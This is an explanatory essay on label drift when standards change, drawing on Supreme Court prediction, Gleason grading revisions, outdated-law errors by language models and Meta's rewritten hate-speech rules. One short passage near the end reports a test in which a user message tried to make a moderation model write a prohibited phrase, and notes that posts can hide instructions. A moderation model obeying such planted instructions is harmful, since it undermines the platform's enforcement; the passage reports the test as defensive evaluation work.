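The longest chronological test, *A General Approach for Predicting the Behavior of the Supreme Court* (Katz, Bommarito and Blackman, 2016), predicted each US Supreme Court term from 1816 to 2015 using only earlier terms. Its model correctly predicted 70.2% of 28,000 case outcomes and 71.9% of the justices' votes. Always predicting that the court would uphold the lower court would have been right in about 60% of cases. The model kept all its old records, but its inputs included each justice's voting history up to that point, such as how often the justice had voted to reverse. Such inputs let a model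 follow changes in a court's membership without discarding old records.

### How many years to keep

The simplest way to limit the influence of old records is a *window*, which keeps only the most recent years. Shortening the window removes more of the decisions made under an older standard, but it also leaves fewer cases, so chance has a larger effect.

Suppose the electricians' board receives 100 similar applications a year and approves about half of them. The clerk wants to estimate the current approval rate. With one year of decisions, the variance due to chance is 50 × 50 / 100 = 25 squared percentage points, a typical error of 5 points. Averaging k years divides the variance by k. But if the true rate moves d points a year in one direction, the average describes the middle of the window, which lies (k − 1)/2 years before the latest year. The expected squared error is

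25/k + (d(k − 1)/2)²

| Years averaged | No drift | 2 points a year | 5 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 13.5 | 18.8 |
| 3 | 8.3 | 12.3 | 33.3 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 15.3 | 62.5 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 21.0 | 105.0 |

A three-year window of records is best when the rate drifts by 2 points a year, and a two-year window is best when it drifts by 5. Without drift, the clerk should use every year available. If the clerk wants to predict next year's rate instead, the gap between the records and the predicted year grows by one year, so the best window shrinks to two years for a 2-point drift and one year for a 5-point drift.

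Rare kinds of application need longer windows. With only 10 similar applications a year and a drift of 2 points, a five-year window is best. A single compromise window for the whole file is therefore too long for common kinds and too short for rare ones. After a sudden change with a known date, the window for the affected cases should usually start on that date.

The clerk rarely knows how fast the drift is. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, developed a rule that works without this knowledge. It starts with the latest case and keeps doubling the window, comparing results from the last r cases with results from the last 2r. When the two differ by more than a set threshold, it stops and keeps the shorter window. They prove that the resulting error is at most a constant multiple of the bound they could guarantee if they knew the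 best window in advance.

That constant matters for small institutions. For a single approval rate, with standard statistical bounds and a 5% chance of failure, the threshold keeps the rule from stopping before about 1,000 cases, even if the board went from approving everyone to approving nobody. A clerk with 100 cases a year would need a lower threshold and would lose the guarantee.

Another option is to test window lengths on past records. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) describes choosing a model's settings by training on a few consecutive periods, testing on the next ones, then moving forward and repeating. The clerk could do this with two-year, three-year and five-year windows and compare their errors. But ten years of records, with three years for training and two for testing, give only six overlapping tests. The window that worked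 best in the past may also be wrong after a sudden change.

### Fading weights

A window gives full weight to a decision from three years ago and drops it a year later. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) points out that results can jump when an unusual batch of old cases leaves the window. *Fading weights* avoid this by making each case count less as it ages.

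If each year counts half as much as the year after it, the latest year gets about 50% of the weight, the year before 25%, then 12.5%, and so on. For the board with a drift of 2 points a year and a long record, this gives an expected squared error of 12.3, the same as the three-year window, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. With fading, the clerk doesn't need to keep old cases, because each update gives half the weight to the old average and half to the new year.

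The weights can also follow a schedule. *Distributed Optimization with Streaming Data* (2026) describes one that favours recent cases at first, so that the model adapts quickly, then gradually moves towards equal weights for stability. An institution could restart such a schedule after each reform. *PILOT*, by Cao and colleagues, applies fading to precedents. When it searches for similar past cases, it lowers the similarity scores of older ones, so an old case needs a closer match to be selected.

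### Further training in date order

Engineers can also continue training an existing model on newer cases. Ovcharov trained the models on the pre-war decisions, then on those from 2014–2021, then on the newest. After the last stage, the general base model scored 71.2 on pre-war cases and 59.7 on the newest. The large one scored 71.9 and 60.6.

Ovcharov recommends this method because the models learned the new cases without forgetting the old ones. But training on the newest decisions alone gave scores of 60.3 and 59.1 on the newest cases, so the more than 220,000 older training decisions made almost no difference there. The older decisions raised scores on pre-war cases by 2 to 3 points, so keeping them did these models no harm but mainly helped them predict old kinds of cases.

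Training in reverse order, with the newest decisions first and the pre-war ones last, worked badly. The general models scored only 45.2 and 49.9 on the newest cases, in a single run each, and the base model did no better than one that had never seen a decision from after 2013. Ovcharov did not train a model on all three periods in mixed order, so the study can't show whether training in date order is better than just using all the records.

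*ChronosLex* did make that comparison, on six sets of legal documents. In its main test, training in date order gave better results on three sets and worse results on the other three, including both sets of Strasbourg cases. The paper attributes the worse results to overfitting, in which the model adjusts too closely to the most recent cases.

A common remedy is *replay*, which mixes some old cases into each round of training. With replay, the score for predicting violations in Strasbourg rose from 65.9 to 68.6, above the 67.0 for mixed order. In *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026), a small model learned four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting, and replaying examples it had generated itself eliminated forgetting. In *Replay on Demand*, Thede and Chen (2026) chose which material to replay based on what the model was currently forgetting, and this matched or beat fixed mixtures.

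Both papers treat forgetting as a loss, but an institution may want its model to forget an abandoned rule. If the electricians' board stops accepting three years of experience, replaying old approvals of applicants with only three years teaches the model the wrong answer. The clerk should leave those cases out of the replay, just as a court's engineers should leave out overruled precedents.

The clerk should still store old records, because an old standard can return. *Data Reuse in Non-Stationary Learning* (Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi, 2026) studies a quantity that switches between a few recurring values. A learner's total error grows with the square root of the number of switches if it starts afresh after each one, but only with the square root of the number of distinct values if it can recognise each value and reuse all the matching data. For a board that switched 18 times between two standards,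 reuse would cut the error to roughly a third.

In practice, the learner detects switches late, so it stores some cases under the wrong standard and repeats the mistake each time it reuses them. Gafni and colleagues therefore limit how much each stored block of data can influence later estimates. Labelling each case with the rule in force, as with the patent records, reduces the problem, but this is harder long after the decision, even for legislation with published dates. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) found that language models with good knowledge of the law still have difficulty identifying which version governs a particular case.

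## Prostate cancer grading: judging old cases again

The Ukrainian records contained one decision per claim. Pathology departments often keep the tissue they have examined, so a pathologist can grade the same sample again years later.

To diagnose prostate cancer, a doctor takes thin cores of tissue with a needle, and a pathologist examines them under a microscope. The usual grading system dates from the 1960s, when the pathologist Donald Gleason sorted the cancer's growth into five patterns. Pattern 1 has well-formed, densely packed glands, and pattern 5 has almost no glands. Gleason added the numbers of the two most common patterns in a sample to get a score from 2 to 10. A tumour with mostly pattern 3 and some pattern 4 scores 3 + 4 = 7.

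A small difference in judgment can change the treatment. *Current grading of prostate cancer* (Gonzalez Belisario and van Leenders, 2025) describes a sample that is 96% pattern 3 and 4% tissue that could pass for pattern 4 or pattern 5. If the pathologist chooses 4, the score is 7 and the patient may qualify for active surveillance, in which doctors monitor the cancer instead of treating it. If the pathologist chooses 5, the score is 8 and the patient has high-risk disease that requires treatment.

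The International Society of Urological Pathology (ISUP) revised the criteria in 2005, 2014 and 2019. In 2005 the society told pathologists to give needle samples scores below 5 rarely, if ever. It also assigned most cribriform (sieve-like) growth to pattern 4 and redefined the score as the most common pattern plus the *highest* one. A needle sample with 60% pattern 3, 38% pattern 4 and 2% pattern 5 therefore went from 3 + 4 = 7 to 3 + 5 = 8, even if the pathologist saw the same patterns in it. In 2014 the society assigned all remaining cribriform growth to pattern 4 and adopted five grade groups, from group 1 (scores up to 6) to group 5 (scores of 9 and 10).

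### The same samples, ten years later

*Prostate Cancer and the Will Rogers Phenomenon* (Albertsen, Hanley and colleagues, 2005) studied samples from 1,858 American men diagnosed between 1990 and 1992. When a pathologist with expertise in prostate cancer reread the samples between 2002 and 2004, the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.8. According to *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a 2023 evidence review, the rereading raised the scores of 171 of the 454 samples that had originally scored 6.

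Albertsen and colleagues then calculated the death rate from prostate cancer twice, once with the old scores and once with the new ones, adjusting both to the same mix of scores. The rate was 2.08 deaths per 100 person-years with the old scores and 1.50 with the new ones, which is 28% lower. Both calculations used the same men and the same dates of death, so the lower rate did not mean that anyone had lived longer.

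The second reading ended before the 2005 revision, so scores rose before ISUP changed its criteria. An engineer who labelled each record with the edition in force at the time would have put 1991 and 2003 under the same standard, even though grading had changed between them. Patent eligibility decisions after 2021 also changed without a new rule.

Albertsen told Urology Times, in *Decade long Gleason shift may influence study conclusions*, that anyone comparing new patients with historical ones should have the old slides reread, because "the yardstick has changed". Few researchers have tested for such a change. The 2023 review screened 233 abstracts for evidence that the threshold for a score of 6 had drifted, found four usable studies, and rated two of them at high risk of bias.

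### The Will Rogers phenomenon

The effect on death rates is named after the comedian Will Rogers, who is said to have joked that people who moved from Oklahoma to California raised the average intelligence of both states. Suppose a hospital has 100 men with low-grade cancer, of whom 8 die within ten years, and 100 with high-grade cancer, of whom 40 die. The low-grade group includes 20 borderline cases, who account for 4 of its 8 deaths. Pathologists then start classing borderline cases as high-grade.

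| | Men | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low grade, old criteria | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| High grade, old criteria | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| Low grade, new criteria | 80 | 4 | 5% |
| High grade, new criteria | 120 | 44 | 37% |
| All men, either criteria | 200 | 48 | 24% |

The death rate falls in both grades because the borderline men's rate, 20%, is higher than the average of the group they leave and lower than the average of the group they join. Adjusting for grade makes the comparison worse. If a researcher weights the two grades equally, the death rate appears to fall from 24% to about 21%.

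The change in grading also affects models that use grades as inputs, such as a survival model that treats the pathologist's decision as a recorded fact. A model trained on the old grades would predict that 8% of low-grade men and 40% of high-grade men die. Applied to the same 200 men with their new grades, it would predict about 54 deaths instead of 48. An institution can therefore have a drift problem because another institution changed its standard.

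### Anchor cases

*Anchor cases* are a fixed set of cases that people judge in more than one period, much as examination boards reuse questions to compare pupils from different years. Because the facts, x, stay the same, a difference between the decisions cannot come from a change in the case mix. It has to come from the judging, which includes the criteria, the people who apply them and chance.

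Suppose new members of the electricians' board re-decide 200 randomly chosen old applications, of which the old board approved 100. The new members refuse 30 of those 100 and approve 10 of the other 100, so approvals fall from 100 to 80. If the standard had not changed, each of the 40 reversals would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about once in 450 times. If the old and new boards had instead decided separate groups of 200 applications, approval rates of 50% and 40% would be much weaker evidence of a changed standard, because chance alone would produce a gap that large about once in 20 times and the applicants might also have differed.

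The clerk should choose the anchor cases without regard to the old decision. If the new members saw only old approvals, every reversal would be a refusal, and ordinary inconsistency would look like a stricter standard. The same problem affects studies that regrade only cancers with a score of 6, the lowest score pathologists now normally give. *Race, tumor location, and disease progression among low‐risk prostate cancer patients* reports that regrading surgical specimens under the 2014 criteria moved 200 patients, or 36.0%, from a score of 6 to a higher one. Some of those increases could be ordinary disagreement, since the scores had no room to fall.

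Pathologists, like people who face the same moral choice twice, do not always give the same answer. A repeat reading measures this inconsistency. If the board's new members decide the 200 files again a month later and reverse 20 of their own decisions, ten in each direction, then inconsistency could account for about half of the original 40 reversals, but not for the net loss of 20 approvals.

The method also needs blind grading and a check on consistency, and ProMort, a large Swedish project, used both. Its researchers collected old biopsy slides from men diagnosed between 1998 and 2015. Pathologists graded the slides under the newer criteria without seeing the original grades or knowing which men had died of the disease. One of them read the samples of 60 men twice, to measure consistency. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (Ji, Zelic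 and colleagues, 2025) describes the procedure.

The project obtained and scanned slides for only 67% of the men in its first sample and 83% in its second, partly because some hospitals discard old slides. Ji and colleagues argue that the missing slides caused little bias, since the discarding did not depend on the diagnosis. This argument would not hold for an institution that kept files only for refused or disputed cases.

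Pathologists who regrade old cases have less to go on than the first pathologist did, even with a complete set of slides. The first pathologist could usually order another slice or a special stain for a doubtful sample, but the ProMort pathologists could not. The electricians' board has a similar problem with its telephone references. New members who see only the forms may decide differently because they know less. The clerk can avoid this by starting a set of anchor cases now. If members decide 200 files from paper alone this year and again in three years, both decisions will rest on the same information.

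Knowing the outcome can also distort a second reading. A board member who knows that an electrician later caused a fire will probably judge the old application more harshly. Hiding individual outcomes does not completely solve this problem. The ProMort pathologists knew that the samples included an unusually large number of men who had died, and Ji and colleagues warn that this could have led the pathologists to give higher grades without realising it.

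### Separating the criteria from the reader

In *Prognostic Utility of the Gleason Grading System Revisions and Histopathological Factors*, Zelic, Giunchi and colleagues (2022) compared original and new scores for 707 men from ProMort's second sample. The new score was higher for 426 (60.3%) and lower for 46 (6.5%). Inconsistent grading alone would not normally produce about nine increases for every decrease.

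But the revised criteria may not explain the whole difference. Two specialists did the second reading, while the original scores came from many hospitals. The researchers also gave each man the highest score found in any of his cores, which the original pathologists may not have done. Albertsen's comparison has a similar weakness, because one specialist replaced an unknown number of original readers. Readers can differ considerably. Ji, Zelic and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology*, cite a Dutch study of 35,258 patients in which over half of the laboratories deviated significantly from the national average, and 71% had significant differences among their own pathologists.

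Zelic and colleagues derived both an old score and a new one for each man from a single reading, so the same pathologist was behind both. Their pathologists scored each sample and recorded whether it contained cribriform growth or poorly formed glands. The researchers then approximated the pre-2005 score by changing pattern 4 back to pattern 3 wherever it depended on those features.

They used the two scores to test whether the revisions had made grading more useful. They measured the probability that a man who died of prostate cancer ranks above a man who did not, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This probability was 0.808 for the 2014 score. Undoing the change for cribriform growth lowered it to 0.785, while undoing only the change for poorly formed glands gave 0.800, which was not significantly different. The revision therefore seems to have helped mainly by moving cribriform growth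 to pattern 4. The benefit was modest and shrank to about 0.01 once the model also included age, tumour stage and a blood test.

The reconstruction was imperfect because the pathologists had not assigned patterns 1 and 2, and had used the highest remaining pattern where the old rule required the second most common. Still, it shows why an institution should record the findings behind a decision. If the electricians' board stores the number of complaints and not just "unsuitable", the clerk can later work out what the decision would have been under a different rule.

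### Reference labels for AI grading

Developers train an AI grading system on samples that people have already graded, and test it on others. They have chosen these grades, called *reference labels*, in several ways. *Pathologist-Level Grading of Prostate Biopsies with Artificial Intelligence* (2019) used one experienced specialist's labels for training and compared the system with an international panel. *Artificial Intelligence Assistance Significantly Improves Gleason Grading of Prostate Biopsies by Pathologists* (2020) describes a test set that three specialists graded separately under the 2014 criteria, with a majority vote for some of the cases where they differed slightly.

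Recent studies still use both approaches. *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (2025) took one pathologist's grades as the main reference for 339 slides from the Middle East and used other pathologists for comparison. *Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool* (2026) compared both its system and the consensus of 11 pathologists with a separately established ground truth.

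A single reader applies a fairly consistent standard, but the system may learn that person's habits. A panel reduces the influence of any one reader, but if all its members follow the 2014 edition, their vote still produces labels based on that edition. The year alone may not identify the edition, since *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2025) notes that two professional bodies updated the system in 2019.

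Some researchers keep the old grades and translate them. *Predicting prostate cancer specific-mortality with artificial intelligence-based Gleason grading* (2021) used Austrian surgical samples from 1995 to 2014 and converted the scores in the original reports to the newer grade groups. The conversion changes the name of the grade but not the judgment behind it, so if a pathologist in 1998 called a cribriform gland pattern 3, the converted grade still treats it as pattern 3. The study's 2020 preprint reports that AI measurements separated patients by risk better than the grades in the original reports. Part of that advantage could come from the older criteria, because the grades that Zelic and colleagues' pathologists gave without AI also predicted deaths better than the original grades.

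Ji and colleagues instead replaced the old labels with new grades from one pathologist. They tested a system called GleasonAI against these grades on 10,366 cores from 1,028 men in ProMort. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones; 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. GleasonAI scored 0.86 in both ProMort samples. Much of this agreement came from telling cancer from healthy tissue, and on cancerous cores alone GleasonAI scored 0.71 and 0.68.

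On 347 randomly chosen cores that three pathologists had graded, the pathologists' average agreement with each other ranged from 0.90 to 0.94, and the system's agreement with them was 0.90. On 548 cores that two pathologists had already disagreed about, those figures were 0.57 to 0.67 and 0.62. The choice of anchor cases therefore affects how consistent the judges appear.

The new labels also let the researchers test the effect of old slides. After they balanced the mix of grades, GleasonAI scored 0.83 on samples from 1998–2001 and 0.87 on those from 2012–2015. Two systems built on general-purpose pathology models, UNI and Virchow2, matched GleasonAI on recent samples but did progressively worse on older ones. A change in criteria cannot explain that decline, since the same pathologist had graded all the samples. The decline probably comes from the slides, because they fade and laboratories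 used to prepare them differently. With the original grades as labels, the researchers could not have separated the effect of the slides from that of a changing standard.

### Testing a system against another edition

GleasonAI's stable scores do not show that it can handle revised criteria, because the criteria did not change during the test. It is also unclear how closely those criteria matched the ones used to train the system. Ji and colleagues wrote in 2026 that the new grades followed the standard used in training, but their 2025 protocol lists differences between the two sets of guidelines as a limitation.

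Suppose a system trained under an older edition agrees with a pathologist on 90 of 100 samples, including 18 of the 20 that contain small cribriform glands. The new edition raises the grade of all 20. The system still agrees with the pathologist on 72 of the other 80 samples, but on at most 2 of the 20, so its agreement drops from 90% to 74% or less even though it reads the tissue as well as before. Nearly all the new errors would be grades that are too low, and a developer could look for that pattern before deciding that the system had failed.

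The developer would then need new labels only for the samples with cribriform growth, as with the patent grants that a stricter rule puts in doubt. But old reports may not mention the feature, in which case someone has to look at the slides again.

Real comparisons are harder to interpret. *Tumor evolution metrics predict recurrence beyond 10 years* (Fernandez-Mateos, Cresswell and colleagues, 2024) compared an AI grader with two sets of human grades for 250 men in a radiotherapy trial. Pathologists at various hospitals gave the original grades between 1997 and 2012. One specialist graded the samples again in 2017 and 2018 under the 2014 criteria, without seeing the original grades. On average, the AI grades differed from the original ones by 1.1 grade groups and from the new ones by 0.92, while the two sets of human grades differed from each other by 0.84.

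The AI was slightly closer to the newer edition, but the edition may not be the reason. A single specialist may grade more consistently than many hospitals do. The AI also combined samples in an unusual way, placing a man in group 5 only if all his samples were in group 5. This is partly why it gave 113 of the 250 men a lower grade than the specialist did.

Zelic and colleagues' method could support a cleaner test. Researchers could derive labels under both editions from one reading of the same slides, train one system on each set of labels, and test both systems against both sets on slides kept out of training. Because the slides and the reader would be the same for both editions, a larger error on the other edition's labels would come from the difference in criteria.

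## Overruled precedents and rewritten moderation rules: giving the model the current text

Developers of a cancer-grading system choose its labels, so they can replace those that follow an old edition. But a large language model learns from an enormous amount of text that nobody has sorted into current and outdated rules. In 1987, for example, the US Supreme Court held in *Booth v. Maryland* that a jury considering a death sentence could not hear how the murder had affected the victim's family. The Court overruled that decision in 1991, in *Payne v. Tennessee*. The opinions and articles that state the 1987 rule still exist, so a model's training text probably contains both rules. Training rewards a model for predicting this text, so a rule that appears more often has more influence. A rule that stood for fifty years has usually left far more text than its replacement from last year.

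### Identifying an overruled case

Zhang, Savelka and Ashley (2025), in *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?*, tested whether models can tell from a Supreme Court opinion which earlier decision it overruled. They used 236 pairs of cases in which a majority of the Court explicitly overruled the earlier case in the later one. They gave the model the full text of each later ruling, typically about 17,600 words, and set three tasks: name the overruled case or cases, say whether the later case overruled the earlier one (always true), and say whether the earlier case overruled the later one (always false).

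| Model | Named every overruled case | Confirmed the true statement | Rejected the reversed statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2% | 75.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 42.4% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5% | 6.4% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8% | 11.9% | 91.9% |
| Qwen3 | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

Some wrong answers were incomplete. *Payne* overruled both *Booth* and a 1989 decision, and one response named only the 1989 decision. Others named a case that the opinion mentions but does not overrule. For a 1914 ruling, Flash-Lite named a 1925 case, which the opinion could not have cited.

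On the true statements, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times. GPT-5 did so only 3 times, but it denied 55 real overrulings, which is a worse mistake than answering "unknown" for a lawyer who relies on the answer. The perfect scores on the reversed statements mean less than they seem to, because a model can reject those statements from the dates alone.

GPT-5 named the overruled cases for 82% of pairs from 1954–2025, 54% from 1882–1953 and 35% from 1810–1881. Zhang and colleagues attribute the lower scores on older pairs to mostly modern training text. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores fell much less, from 75% to 72% and then 65%. The earliest period has only 17 pairs.

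These models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may do better. The models were also given the overruling opinion, so the test measures reading more than memory and can't show which rule a model would apply without the opinion.

### The law a model applies by default

*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* tested this directly, with newer models. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021, but the old statutes still govern many earlier events, so a court deciding a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016 may have to apply the old law. The researchers gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the facts and claims from Chinese judgments of 2022–2024 and asked them which provisions applied, and in which version. A score of 1 meant an exact match with the provisions the court had cited.

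All nine models scored above 0.70 when the Civil Code governed the case and below 0.25 when an older statute did. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors came from applying the Civil Code to a case under the old law. This happened even though text about the older rules had accumulated for decades. Perhaps the models default to whatever law recent text describes as being in force.

The models identified which version of the law a provision came from 88–100% of the time, so ignorance of the old law was not the main problem. A short reminder to consider the timing of events raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score on old-law cases from about 0.14 to about 0.5, but Claude Opus 4.6 reached only about 0.1.

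A default to recent law doesn't help with an amendment passed after training. For *Asking For An Old Friend*, Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) wrote 115 questions about German statutes that had changed after two models' training data ended. In one, a tenant objects to an eviction notice by email in February 2025. Until the end of 2024 the objection needed a handwritten signature, but since January 1, 2025 an email has been enough.

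Without the text of the law, ChatGPT-5.1 reached a fully correct outcome on 40% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 3.7 on 24%. Many of the questions have a yes-or-no answer, so random guessing might have scored higher. The researchers had chosen questions on which the old rule gives the wrong answer, and the models mostly applied the old rule. This result and the Chinese one are both consistent with models defaulting to the law as it stood shortly before their training ended.

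Prior and colleagues then built a system that finds the date in the question, discards every version of a provision that was not in force on that date, and gives the model the most relevant of the rest. This raised correct outcomes to 83–87%. On questions about older events, Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 35% to about 80% and DeepSeek V3.2 from 37% to between 44% and 50%. Web search was less reliable. It got 47% and 63% on the recent amendments, and on the historical questions it did markedly worse for events before late 2014, probably because search engines favour current versions. An institution that wants to supply the right text therefore needs a dated archive of its rules, like the list of eligibility rules for patents.

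### Meta's rewritten rules

Social media platforms also change their rules, and they have large records of moderators' decisions under the old ones. On January 7, 2025, Meta replaced its policy on hate speech with one on "hateful conduct" for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page gives the current text and marks what changed. The policy protects people from attacks based on characteristics such as race, religion, sex and sexual orientation, and has two tiers of severity. Most of the changes made it more lenient:

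| Reason for an old removal | Status under the current text |
|---|---|
| Calling gay or transgender people mentally ill | Explicitly allowed |
| Arguing that women should not serve in the military or police | Explicitly allowed |
| Calling for transgender people's exclusion from certain restrooms or sports | Explicitly allowed |
| Claiming that a protected group does not exist | No longer listed |
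| Saying "I hate" about a protected group | Unclear |
| Calling an ethnic group thieves | Still banned, but in the less severe tier |
| Comparing an ethnic group to insects | Still banned |

Fortune (2025) also confirmed that Holocaust denial and Blackface remained banned. Since the rules mostly became more lenient, the decisions in doubt are mainly removals, just as they were mainly refusals after the 2019 patent guidance. An engineer can sort the removals only if each record gives the specific ground, because a record that says only "hate speech" could belong in any row of the table.

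When a moderation rule changes, outdated removals in the training data should be relabelled, not just deleted. Suppose a classifier learns from 1,000 removals, of which 60 called gay people mentally ill, which the rules now allow, and 200 said the same about ethnic or religious groups, which the rules still prohibit. If an engineer deletes the 60, the classifier will probably keep removing posts like them, because the 200 very similar posts are still labelled as violations. Relabelling the 60 as allowed lets the classifier learn the exception.

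Moving a rule from one tier to another can change decisions. Meta protects immigrants and refugees, as such, only from attacks in the more severe tier. The old policy put accusations of theft in that tier, whereas the current one puts "basic criminality" in the less severe tier. Read literally, the old policy banned calling immigrants thieves and the current one does not. An engineer who searched only for deleted rules would miss this change.

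The row is marked "unclear" because the text's introduction and its detailed list are in tension. The introduction still includes "expressions of contempt or disgust" among the things Meta removes. But Meta deleted "I hate" and "disgusting" from the detailed list, which now bans only expressions suggesting that a group makes people sick. Moderators may have clearer instructions. The Independent reported that the public page only summarizes far more detailed internal rules, so an outsider can't assume that Meta allows everything it deleted from the page.

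### Supplying the policy with each post

An engineer can give a language model the written policy each time it judges a post, so the model doesn't have to relearn the standard from past decisions. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two models built for this, which anyone can download and run. The operator puts the policy in the model's instructions and submits the post separately, and the model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The operator can change the standard by editing the policy, whereas a conventional classifier would need new labels and retraining.

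The models still learned from human decisions at an earlier stage. OpenAI based them on Safety Reasoner, an internal tool trained by rewarding it for matching experts' judgments under written policies. OpenAI wanted to teach the tool the general skill of applying a policy, which should carry over to new policies.

OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports a test in which each model judged a text under several policies at once. The larger model got 46.3% right, compared with 32.5% for the model it was based on, 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5 and 52.2% for Safety Reasoner. These figures look low partly because one error under any policy made the whole answer wrong. With five policies and independent errors, a model that was right 86% of the time on each would get all five right only 47% of the time. On two public moderation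 datasets, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model's F1 scores were 82.9 and 79.3, each about 2.5 points above the original model's score.

None of these comparisons includes a classifier trained for the task. OpenAI says classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still do better, but gives no figures.

The other limitation OpenAI names is the computing power that safety reasoning needs, which was as much as 16% of the total in some of its recent launches. OpenAI reduces this by using small, fast classifiers to pick out the content that needs a closer look. These classifiers have to be broad, because if they learned to recognise violations of the old policy, posts that only the new policy bans might never reach the larger model. OpenAI trains its own to recognise a subject area, such as biology, which makes this less likely.

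A user might also hide instructions to the model in a post. OpenAI tested a related attack in which a user message tried to make the model write a phrase that its instructions prohibited. The larger model resisted 73% of the time and the smaller one 51%, both worse than the models they were based on. The test used ordinary chat, so the rates may differ in moderation, but a platform should test how the model handles hidden instructions before relying on it.

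### Where the written policy is not enough

A policy cannot describe every case. For example, Meta bans "serious insults", and moderators' past decisions showed how serious an insult had to be. A model given only the policy text has to set that threshold itself. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends adding four to six short labelled examples of borderline cases. After a policy change, someone has to label those examples again under the new text.

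Writing a longer policy can fill some of the gaps. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a full policy from a short description. Models were more accurate with these drafts than with bare definitions or labelled examples. But a draft based on web sources fills gaps with other people's rules, so the institution must check that it agrees with them. A policy can also be too long. OpenAI's guide suggests 400 to 600 tokens (word fragments), or a few hundred words, as the best range, and says that accuracy drops slightly with each extra policy. Meta's public summary alone is longer than 1,000 words.

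In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) compared using written policies with using past cases when a policy changes. The researchers, most of whom work at the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu, collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women. Expert moderators sorted the posts into four risk levels. A policy revision that added exceptions then changed the labels of 10,000 posts.

Their own system, CaseLaw, keeps a library of 40,000 labelled posts. It finds the 16 posts most similar to a new one, and each that is similar enough counts as a vote for its current label. If none is similar enough, a person decides. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected posts in the library, and nobody retrains the model. The table shows recall, the share of posts at each risk level that a system classified correctly, averaged over the four levels.

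| System | Original policy | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the written policy only | 49.8% | 46.1% |
| The same model after training on labelled posts | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| CaseLaw with relabelled posts | 83.9% | 82.8% |

The model did worst with the written policy alone, even after the revision. This is the strongest evidence here against relying on the text alone, though the general-purpose model had no special training in applying policies, and hostility between men and women is often implicit and hard to judge.

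The comparison between CaseLaw and the trained model may be less fair. If nobody retrained the model after the revision, it would keep its 76.6% on the four-fifths of posts whose labels stayed the same, contributing 61.3 points. On the other fifth, its old correct answers would now be wrong and some of its old errors would now be right, adding at most 4.7 points. The total would be between 61.3% and 66.0%, and the reported score is 65.6%. This rough check suggests that the trained model had not learned the new labels. CaseLaw had about 8,000 relabelled posts in its library, if the changes were spread evenly. Its advantage after the revision could therefore come largely from the new labels rather than the voting method.

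Training a moderation model may not always require real past violations. *Summarize, Judge, Refine* (2026) describes a system in which one model summarises a video, image or post in words and another judges the summary against the policy. A judging model trained without real violating examples came within 0.2% of the F1 score of one trained on the full data. If this holds for subtle policies too, a platform could start enforcing a new rule before it has a record of violations.

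### Checking whether the model uses the new text

A model that has the right text may still rely on what it learned in training. Even when Prior and colleagues supplied provisions from the right date, only 70–75% of answers about recent amendments got a perfect score for applying the right version. Some of the other answers may have failed because the system retrieved the wrong provision, so the scores don't show how often a model ignored the text. A model's reasoning isn't a reliable way to find out either. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning can include language that does not reflect the policy it was asked to apply.

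A platform can test whether the model follows the current policy by having it judge the same posts under both the old and the new text. Suppose the platform picks 200 removed posts that the new policy allows and 200 that it still bans. The model should change its answer on all of the first 200 and none of the others. If it changes its answer on only 150 of the first group, it is still applying the old standard to a quarter of the affected posts. If such posts were rare, these errors would barely lower the model's accuracy across all posts.

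### Labelling facts and judging violations

A platform that needs new labels might try to save work by asking people to record only facts, such as whether each old post insults someone's character. Software could then apply whichever policy is in force, and the platform would never have to ask anyone again when the policy changed.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that inferring violations from people's descriptions of an image or comment produces different labels from asking people whether it breaks the rule. They made up a dress code, a school meal policy, a pet policy for apartment buildings and guidelines for online comments. Each banned anything with at least one of three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each policy, 20 people labelled the features of each of 2,000 images or comments without seeing the rule, and the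 researchers inferred violations from their answers. Another 20 saw the rule and judged directly whether the image or comment broke it.

People found fewer violations when they judged directly whether the rule was broken, although the two methods should logically give the same result. The average difference was 15 to 20 percentage points for meals and pets, and less than 8 points for clothing and comments. Differences were usually more common when people disagreed about the facts. Telling the first group what the labels were for, such as deciding whether clothes suited an office, did not remove the difference. Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

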